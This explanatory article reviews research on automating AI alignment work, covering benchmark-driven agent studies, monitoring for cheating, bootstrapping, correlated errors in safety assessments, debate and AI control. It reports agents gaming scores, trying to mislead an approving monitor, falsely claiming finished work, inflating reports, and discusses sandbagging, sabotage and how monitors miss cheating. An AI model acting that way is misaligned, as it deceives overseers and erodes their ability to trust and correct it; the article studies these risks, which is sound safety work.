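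For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could train it for about 30 minutes per attempt on one high-end chip. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

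Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean. With three benchmarks, a method that closes 90%, 60% and 40% of the gaps scores (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.6. A method that closes 90% and 60% of the first two gaps but none of the third scores zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others.

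According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with sycophancy at the low end. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, an automated audit similar to those that had made Leike more optimistic, and the models behaved better on almost every failure.

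This is broader evidence of transfer than the April study provided, but the transfer depended on using several benchmarks at once. When a team of agents worked on one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on a similar one, and made the model worse on another. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three benchmarks for harmful requests. Each team improved results on its own benchmark, with almost no average benefit on the rest.

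Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean better behaviour. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked all the successful methods by benchmark score and audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. The audit rates misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is better:

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
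| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the models' audited behaviour came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The agents' later work raised the benchmark scores but barely changed that behaviour. Four methods per failure are too few to show why. The small models may have had little room left to improve, or the benchmarks may stop tracking the behaviour once a method scores fairly well.

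The methods also made the model worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and these methods all passed.

In a longer experiment on two larger models, agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. They reduced all ten, but found that the easiest way to reduce them further was to make the model refuse harmless requests. On one model, the top attempt scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, but the researchers rejected it because of these refusals. They had expected this problem and written a rule against it, but an agent could, without breaking any rule, exploit a side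 effect that nobody had thought to measure.

The paper's title reflects these limits. An earlier version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety research and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the people.

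But the people each wrote down one idea for someone else to implement, and they never saw the results or had a chance to fix the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. A researcher who saw an idea fail on the first attempt might have fixed it in an afternoon, as the agents could.

Luck also inflates the agents' figure, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the methods' true quality. A single human attempt has no such advantage. Luck explains only part of the agents' lead, though, because their methods did get better over time.

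For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six people closed 20% on average. This comparison is easy to misread because it sets the winners of long searches against typical first attempts. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal, and both used the same basic idea of training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

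Chen and colleagues therefore see the experiment as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training.

Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents returned to similar methods after about 20 attempts.

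This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a lot. The type of problem may explain the difference. For most of the ten failures, published research already contained a technique that worked fairly well, and the agents kept refining it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The April problem had no such technique, so there was more to gain from exploring. The April result may also be partly due to chance, since the study compared only one team of nine for each condition.

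### How much cheating do the monitors miss?

After each run in the August study, an AI monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In two thirds of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In the others, agents had made their training data imitate the tests or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their methods. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a given failure came from cheating.

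A low cheating rate may not be enough when agents make many attempts and people keep only the best. If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of involving cheating, a search of 150 attempts has a 97% chance of including at least one case. If the monitor catches nine out of ten cases, there is about a 30% chance that it will miss at least one. In August this mattered little, because cheating rarely raised an agent's score by much. If cheating raised scores a lot, an undetected case would probably be the attempt people kept.

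Nobody knows how many cases the August monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the scoring itself.

A test by researchers at Meta suggests some caution. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 169 records of research agents that had cheated and asked AI monitors to identify the exact commands responsible. A typical record contained 264 commands, one of them a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cheats and false alarms. This score doesn't translate directly into a miss rate for the August study, because identifying the exact command is harder than noticing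 that something is wrong, and the researchers had artificially inserted the cheating in about three quarters of the records.

Some newer models seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the security startup Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. These figures come from scenarios designed to tempt models to cheat, so they aren't comparable with the 2.4% from real research runs.

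### A weaker Claude model trains a stronger one

Until this point, the agents had been stronger than the models they were training. Bootstrapping requires weaker agents to train stronger models, so Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

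This is an impressive result for so little data, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Anthropic had already given the early version some training with alignment-related examples, so Sonnet 5 didn't start from nothing.
- Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's own training has to deal with many problems that the audit doesn't cover.
- The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
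- Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its student. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the two scored 156 and 158.

Anthropic describes the new dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This comparison is generous to the dataset, which addresses ten known failures, while the production procedure has to produce a model that millions of people can use.

The trial is probably the closest anyone has publicly come to a single step of bootstrapping. It doesn't show whether errors would shrink or grow over many steps. That depends on how well the improved model would do alignment research, which the researchers didn't measure.

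### Research questions without a score

Much research has no score for an agent to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 handle such research by giving them the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives differs from its training data.

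Each agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments, and it couldn't find the answers to its research questions online. The people who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents ran into trouble when early experiments failed.

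One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all its initial ideas within fourteen hours, based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then concluded that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap". In safety research, an honest but unsupported conclusion like this could give people false confidence in a system.

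The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and one agent produced a side result that interested its reviewer. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in general. This agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers didn't have that effect.

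Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and most of the problems recurred. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

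Newer models still have some of these weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of its employees. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the original test in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

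*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although the two in the title lead Epoch's own capabilities index. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The work isn't alignment research, but the reviewers found much the same faults in July. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best public model improved by about 17 points in a month, so the gap to the employee standard may not last long.

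### Can agents build the scores themselves?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can improve almost any score, someone has to check that the score measures the right thing. In the August study, people did this by reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers before accepting each benchmark.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could take over this job. They asked an agent running on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to build benchmarks that would be difficult for other research agents. It had ten rounds to revise each benchmark, using scores from the models that attempted it and criticism from an AI reviewer.

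Working alone, the agent built a benchmark that was nearly useless for telling strong models apart, because Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. The researchers then asked the agent for a benchmark on whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer answers the reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version built from one sentence of instruction and 66 on the version built after a person supplied detailed instructions and a list of sources. On another subject, avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed instructions lowered the score only from 91 to 84.

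The comparison between brief and detailed instructions is more reliable than the comparison with no instructions, because the agent worked alone only once and chose its own subject that time. Human help also mattered later, when the agent had stopped making progress on a third benchmark. Three suggestions from a person lowered Muse Spark's own score to 64, compared with 88 when the agent continued alone.

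An alignment benchmark has to measure something that matters, as well as be difficult. The AI reviewer caught some basic faults, such as answers the agent had accidentally left in files the test-takers could read. It is much harder to tell whether a deception benchmark measures the kind of deception that would matter in a dangerous system. Li and colleagues say people don't yet know how to delegate the judgement of which problems are worth making difficult.

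### How far the contrast goes

The July case studies and the main August experiments both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results isn't simply due to the model. But a score wasn't the only difference between the tasks. In August, an agent could learn from an experiment within about an hour and start each new attempt afresh, while in July it had to manage a single project for six days. The August agents also had to beat ideas that people had written in a day without feedback, while the July agents had to match work that had taken people months.

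These studies therefore don't prove that the agents failed in July because they had no score. None of them included a direct test, which would give agents the same research question twice, once with a reliable score and once without, and have the same experts judge both results.

These results suggest that agents can find useful methods faster and more cheaply than people can when a problem has several good benchmarks and experiments are quick. Some of those methods also work beyond the original tests. On open-ended questions, agents can do most of the engineering, but in the few cases experts have examined closely, the agents' judgement was not good enough for them to work alone.

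Quick experiments may become rarer as models improve. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent can make 50 half-hour attempts in about a day of training, but 50 attempts at three days each would take 150 days if it ran them one after another. The researchers worry that alignment research would then improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

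Anthropic hopes that progress on scored problems will eventually help with unscored ones. If agents found a much better way of learning from a weak teacher, developers might use it to train agents for fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which research projects are worth doing. The method would have to work in a very different field from the one where the agents found it. The best method from April kept almost all of its PGR when the researchers moved it from chat to mathematics, but lost about half on code.

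## Could honest automated research still pass a dangerous system as safe?

A company that uses AI agents for alignment research eventually has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to use. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) that this decision could go catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents is scheming.

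Bowkis and colleagues worry that everyone could do honest research and get results that look convincing, yet the company could still deploy a misaligned model because it sincerely believes the model is safe. They set aside two better-known failures. Scheming agents could sabotage the research, or people and agents might find no way to align the next model, in which case they would at least know that they had failed.

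### The overall safety assessment

In one plan for automating alignment research, each generation of agents helps people study the next. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If a company made a hundred calibrated assessments, each giving a 99% chance that a model isn't scheming, about one of those models would be scheming. If the new model will also do alignment research, the company needs to know whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

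Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model a real chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, signs of deception inside the model, and the behaviour of small models deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the powerful model.

*Automation collapse*, an earlier argument from the same institute, explains why more experiments can't remove the need for this judgement. Suppose an AI invents an alignment method, and people accept it if the resulting models pass a set of tests. They still need an argument that a model which passes those tests is safe, and this argument needs as much scrutiny as the case for a method that people wrote themselves. They could instead check the AI's reasoning about why its method works, but that may be harder. Automation can therefore speed up most of the research but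 still leave the hardest part to people.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks depend on judgement, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which people can do even though the criteria are hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They think deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more capable model is probably one of these.

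Crisp tasks can also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to present the results. These choices affect how useful the test is, and a reviewer who reads only the final report may not notice them.

Scientists have often misjudged evidence for long periods. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could correct such mistakes because the mistakes were survivable and later experiments exposed them. A company that wrongly approves a dangerous model may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

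### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI research will be harder to find.

One reason is that training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, a problem Leike described in 2023. The paper cites tests of models from April 2026 on coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Companies have since released stronger models. The figures support the claim that models learn to look successful, but researchers caught all of these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors get past reviewers.

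Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in ordinary use in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large tasks that were hard to check, they often skipped the difficult parts and wrote reports that made the work look complete. He doesn't think this was deliberate sabotage. When he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would greatly diminish within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it, and an overall safety assessment depends on such tasks.

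Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a deception test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could recognise the test from the file name. Models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle clues in the text, so the agent's writing style might reveal the test even if the file name didn't. Mistakes like these are often easy to correct, but only once somebody notices them.

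A method for aligning superintelligence might even rely on arguments that people can't follow, and then human reviewers couldn't find the errors at all. This is the most speculative of the reasons. Like Leike, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people could still understand what models were doing, so developers hadn't yet faced this difficulty.

Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully. More research means more errors and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. AIs could do the reviewing, but they are not yet reliable. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and had an AI add one flaw to a copy of each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Models then had to pick the sounder plan from each of 1,858 pairs, and got credit only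 if they chose correctly with the plans shown in both orders. Claude Opus 5 did this for 78% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

This score somewhat understates the models' ability, because the researchers removed pairs that several models found easy and estimate from a human check that only about 86% of the pairs are valid. The reasons for the models' mistakes are more worrying than the score. Models sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific, disclosed its weaknesses or followed common practice, and these features would probably impress human reviewers too. One flawed plan left certain failures out of its results. A model called this a red flag when it read the original plan first, but praised the same choice when it read the flawed plan first.

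An AI reviewer may also believe what another AI writes about its own work. Greenblatt found that this sometimes happened even when he told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which agents cheated could get better reviews than runs that achieved more.

The last reason is that agents tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Human science partly corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. Copies of one model share their training data and every number inside them. Even models from different companies are less independent than they might seem:

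- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions. On a scale where 1 means that two models' errors rise and fall together perfectly, the average correlation was 0.77. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it out.

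More capable models may make this problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. None of these studies tested alignment research, but they give little reason to expect that a second AI reviewer will catch what the first one missed.

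### How sound results can lead to a wrong conclusion

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every result in it is sound. Suppose a company thinks its next model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and gives it five tests. A safe model is four times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test, and this model passes all five.

If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four, so five passes bring the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. But if all five tests share one flaw, such as an artificial style that reveals they are tests, any model that passes one may pass the rest. In that case the five passes count as only one, and the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Each test is still as good as the company thought, but the chance that the model is unsafe is one in five instead of about one in a thousand.

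Real tests will usually fall somewhere in between. If *n* similar measurements all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, a standard formula says that they are worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For the five tests, this gives:

| Correlation between tests | Equivalent number of independent tests | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.9% |
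| 0.1 | 3.6 | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 95.9% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |

The middle rows use the correlations for human forecasters and for the three AI models. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the correlation between alignment tests, so the table only illustrates how much its results depend on that correlation.

Running more tests may not help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole family of tests shares a flaw that lets an unsafe model pass as easily as a safe one. If the odds that the model is safe start out even, passing any number of these tests can't raise them above 10 to 1, or about 91%. To become more confident, the company needs a different kind of evidence or a way to rule out the flaw. A large volume of research done by AI could therefore look like much stronger evidence than it is.

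Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume that training brings out one of the many characters a model has learned from text. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong together. The correlations between the papers' errors can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

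One reader, commenting on a summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compared this with the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had priced bundles of loans using correlations from years in which house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable for those years, but the overall position was disastrous when prices fell. The reader doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have prevented this, because nobody involved had a reason to question the assumption behind all the models.

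A company could simplify the correlations by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses the papers, the company has to trust that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents do a small number of new studies that capture what a much larger body of research found. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would indicate better studies. People could then carefully check this smaller set, but if the original research shared a false assumption, the new studies might preserve it.

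### Training agents on easier tasks

If a company can't correct a mistaken assessment, its agents need to do the hard, fuzzy tasks well the first time. Training them on human approval isn't enough, because people approve of some wrong answers. One remedy is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over.

A company might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. An agent that predicts them well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has learned to predict a bad measure. To find out whether its skill carries over to designing experiments, people would have to judge the new experiments, which they couldn't already do reliably.

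Optimists sometimes hope that training on a wider range of checkable tasks will be enough, since models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers could train models on it directly.

A developer could escape this circle with a theory that reliably predicts how training carries over. Hubinger wants researchers to develop one using models they have deliberately misaligned. Since they know what is wrong with these models, they can check their predictions. He thinks the strongest evidence for a future training method may have to come from such experiments, before anyone uses the method on a model that people can't evaluate. The remaining risk is that accidental misalignment will behave differently from misalignment that researchers produce on purpose.

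### Using AI to improve human judgement

The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. For example, when two AIs debate, a person may have to judge only the step on which the AIs disagree.

Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps. The first is that some of the smaller questions remain fuzzy. For example, somebody still has to judge how much an experiment on a small misaligned model reveals about the next large one. Breaking up the question helps only if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research. The second gap is in combining the answers. Debate works most naturally for something like a proof, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But an overall safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other,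 and Bowkis and colleagues find no existing method that handles this satisfactorily.

Recent debate experiments are moderately encouraging about human judges and less so about AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but it didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

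Debate moved people towards the truth, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers. Combining several people's answers by a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These judges weren't experts, the debates were short, and the questions had known answers, so the results may not apply to alignment researchers judging a safety assessment.

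Debate helped AI judges much less. When no one tried to give them false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help, as one would expect if they make many of the same mistakes. This is a serious limitation, because a company with thousands of research agents would need AI to judge most of the agents' work.

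*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from debate, but according to Carro and colleagues it appears only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two other studies used debate in training. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

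Theorists are trying to design rules that make a debate provably reach the correct answer, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a new set. Such proofs need assumptions about the judge. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, which human judges by definition do on hard fuzzy tasks.

A more direct test would be to hide errors in a body of alignment research and see whether experienced researchers, with AI help, can find them. If they missed fairly simple errors, they would be unlikely to catch subtler ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose this test as future work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan to give safety researchers faulty work without telling them, but its author now thinks the design mostly wouldn't work in its current form.

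### Leike's replies

Pfau raised a version of this argument in the comments on Leike's January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that closely related models would make correlated mistakes with no independent group to correct them, and that fuzzy decisions occur throughout the research process, so people can't isolate and check them.

Leike agreed that correlated errors are a real worry. But he expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. If they notice that the agents keep making the same mistake, they can change the agents' instructions. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice, and one correction may even fix a shared mistake in every copy. It is a much weaker answer for the mistakes in the paper, which survive because people approve the results even after evaluating them.

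Leike also argued that most of the fuzzy decisions don't matter much. This is probably true of decisions such as how to organise code. But if a project contains 1,000 fuzzy decisions and 99% are harmless, the other ten could still affect the conclusion, and a reviewer would have to find them. His argument is stronger if the decisions that matter are mostly easy to spot, such as the choice of what to measure.

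He conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that there had been little progress. His best guess in the essay is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help. One workaround is to write a detailed scoring guide for a fuzzy task, let agents optimise their work against it, and revise the guide when the agents find ways to exploit it. This could produce useful research, but people can fix only the loopholes they recognise.

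Pfau's last worry was that human examples will be a poorer guide as models surpass human ability. Leike replied that a human-level automated researcher doesn't need to be much more capable than people, and that developers can collect examples of good judgement from alignment researchers. Pfau answered that an agent which produces many papers' worth of work in a week will develop its own sense of which ideas are promising, which people may not be able to understand. Developers would then have to follow judgements they can't check or give up much of the agents' productivity. Leike's reply works best if developers are willing to accept the lower productivity.

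### Will people discount research done by AI?

Another reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* thought the paper exaggerates the danger of false confidence. This reader expected people to find some bad AI research, realise there must be more, and trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift their views only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity.

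This is plausible, and it would prevent the worst overconfidence. But people who discount new evidence stay close to what they believed before. If a company's leaders already think their next model is 95% likely to be safe, a large amount of weak evidence will leave them near that figure, and they may approve the model. The reader acknowledged that people with different starting beliefs might see the leaders as miscalibrated. Choosing the right discount is also hard. In the example of the five tests, the evidence is 256 times stronger if the tests are independent than if they count as one, and the company may not know which is nearer the truth.

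Better tools might help people decide how much to trust AI studies. A third reader had tried building a display that shows which data and assumptions several studies share, so that people could see which results might fail together. It also let them rerun an experiment with one click. The reader hadn't yet found a version more useful than working with agents as usual.

### Would people do better without AI?

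Purely human research can go wrong in the same ways, because people also rely on imperfect measures of alignment, share assumptions and misjudge how separate pieces of evidence fit together. Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment unaided already assumes that people could recognise a solution. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* observed that people find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal.

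This reply shows that automation doesn't create the whole problem, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same basic flaws. But it doesn't show that AI research would be as trustworthy as human research. Carlsmith adds that people judging a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research, not just to please them. They may lack that evidence about an AI.

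The slower pace of human research could also be an advantage. If researchers take ten years to build the case for a model's safety, other people have time to repeat the experiments, question the assumptions and find that several results depend on the same mistake. If agents build the case in a month, the company may act on it before anyone has made these checks. A company could get some of the same benefit by waiting before it relies on the agents' results. Whether it can wait depends on how close its rivals are to building a dangerous system of their own.

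## What can be gained from AI systems that are not trusted?

If a company can't rule out that its AI is scheming, it would lose a great deal of labour by refusing to use the AI for safety research. AI control would let the company use the system under safeguards designed for the possibility of sabotage, and use the results to help make later systems safe.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, presents control as a second line of defence alongside alignment, so that scheming leads to catastrophe only if both fail. For example, if there is a 30% chance that a model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would defeat the safeguards, the risk of catastrophe from scheming is 3%. Without safeguards, it could be as high as 30%.

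Companies that are serious about security already treat their own staff this way. They can't be sure that every employee is loyal, so they try to limit the damage a few disloyal ones could do.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also think control is much easier to test than alignment. A scheming model can fake good motives, but control depends on what the model can do. A red team can try repeatedly to defeat the safeguards, while a model that tries and fails may reveal that it is scheming. But if testing puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the two researchers think the real figure is probably 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed something.

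Control includes confining the AI, for example by cutting it off from the internet, but confinement isn't enough, because research is useful only if people take the results out and rely on them. If a company uses an AI's code to train its next model, any flaw in the code becomes part of the training process, however well the company has isolated the AI that wrote it.

### More chances to catch sabotage

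Suppose a scheming AI sabotages its work and reviewers have a 10% chance of catching each attempt. If the AI is carrying out a pivotal act, it has to betray its developers only once, so they catch it 10% of the time. A research programme has many smaller parts. If the AI has to spoil twenty of them, and the reviewers' chances are independent, the probability that they catch at least one attempt is

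1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

With seven attempts, the AI is already more likely than not to give itself away.

Catching one sabotage attempt can be enough, because the company can then recheck everything else the AI has written. Rechecking would not help after a pivotal act that killed everyone. Redwood Research counts catching a scheming AI as a success in itself, because the company would then know it had a serious problem and would be more likely to stop until it had a credible solution. An AI that expects people to catch it might also decide against sabotage, and the company would then get honest work from a system with bad intentions.

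The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has found a kind of sabotage that reviewers never notice, and that otherwise they catch each attempt 20% of the time. They still catch 10% of attempts on average, but their chance of catching at least one in twenty is only about 49%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 50%.

Control also fails if a single error is enough. If a company relies on one test to decide whether its next model is safe, the AI only needs to spoil that test, and the odds are the same as for a pivotal act. Control therefore works best when no important decision depends on a single piece of the AI's work.

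The AI might also withhold effort, which researchers call sandbagging. It could hand in mediocre ideas and keep the good ones to itself, leaving no flaw for anyone to find. Carlsmith calls the prospect of getting research at the level of top human experts from scheming AIs "quite scary", and thinks it would probably require strong methods of judging the research itself.

Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, so training should select against a system that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to cause trouble. This is convincing for work that a program can score, because a model that deliberately writes slow code will score lower than one that doesn't. It is less convincing for alignment ideas that people didn't know were possible, because they wouldn't notice if a system withheld them.

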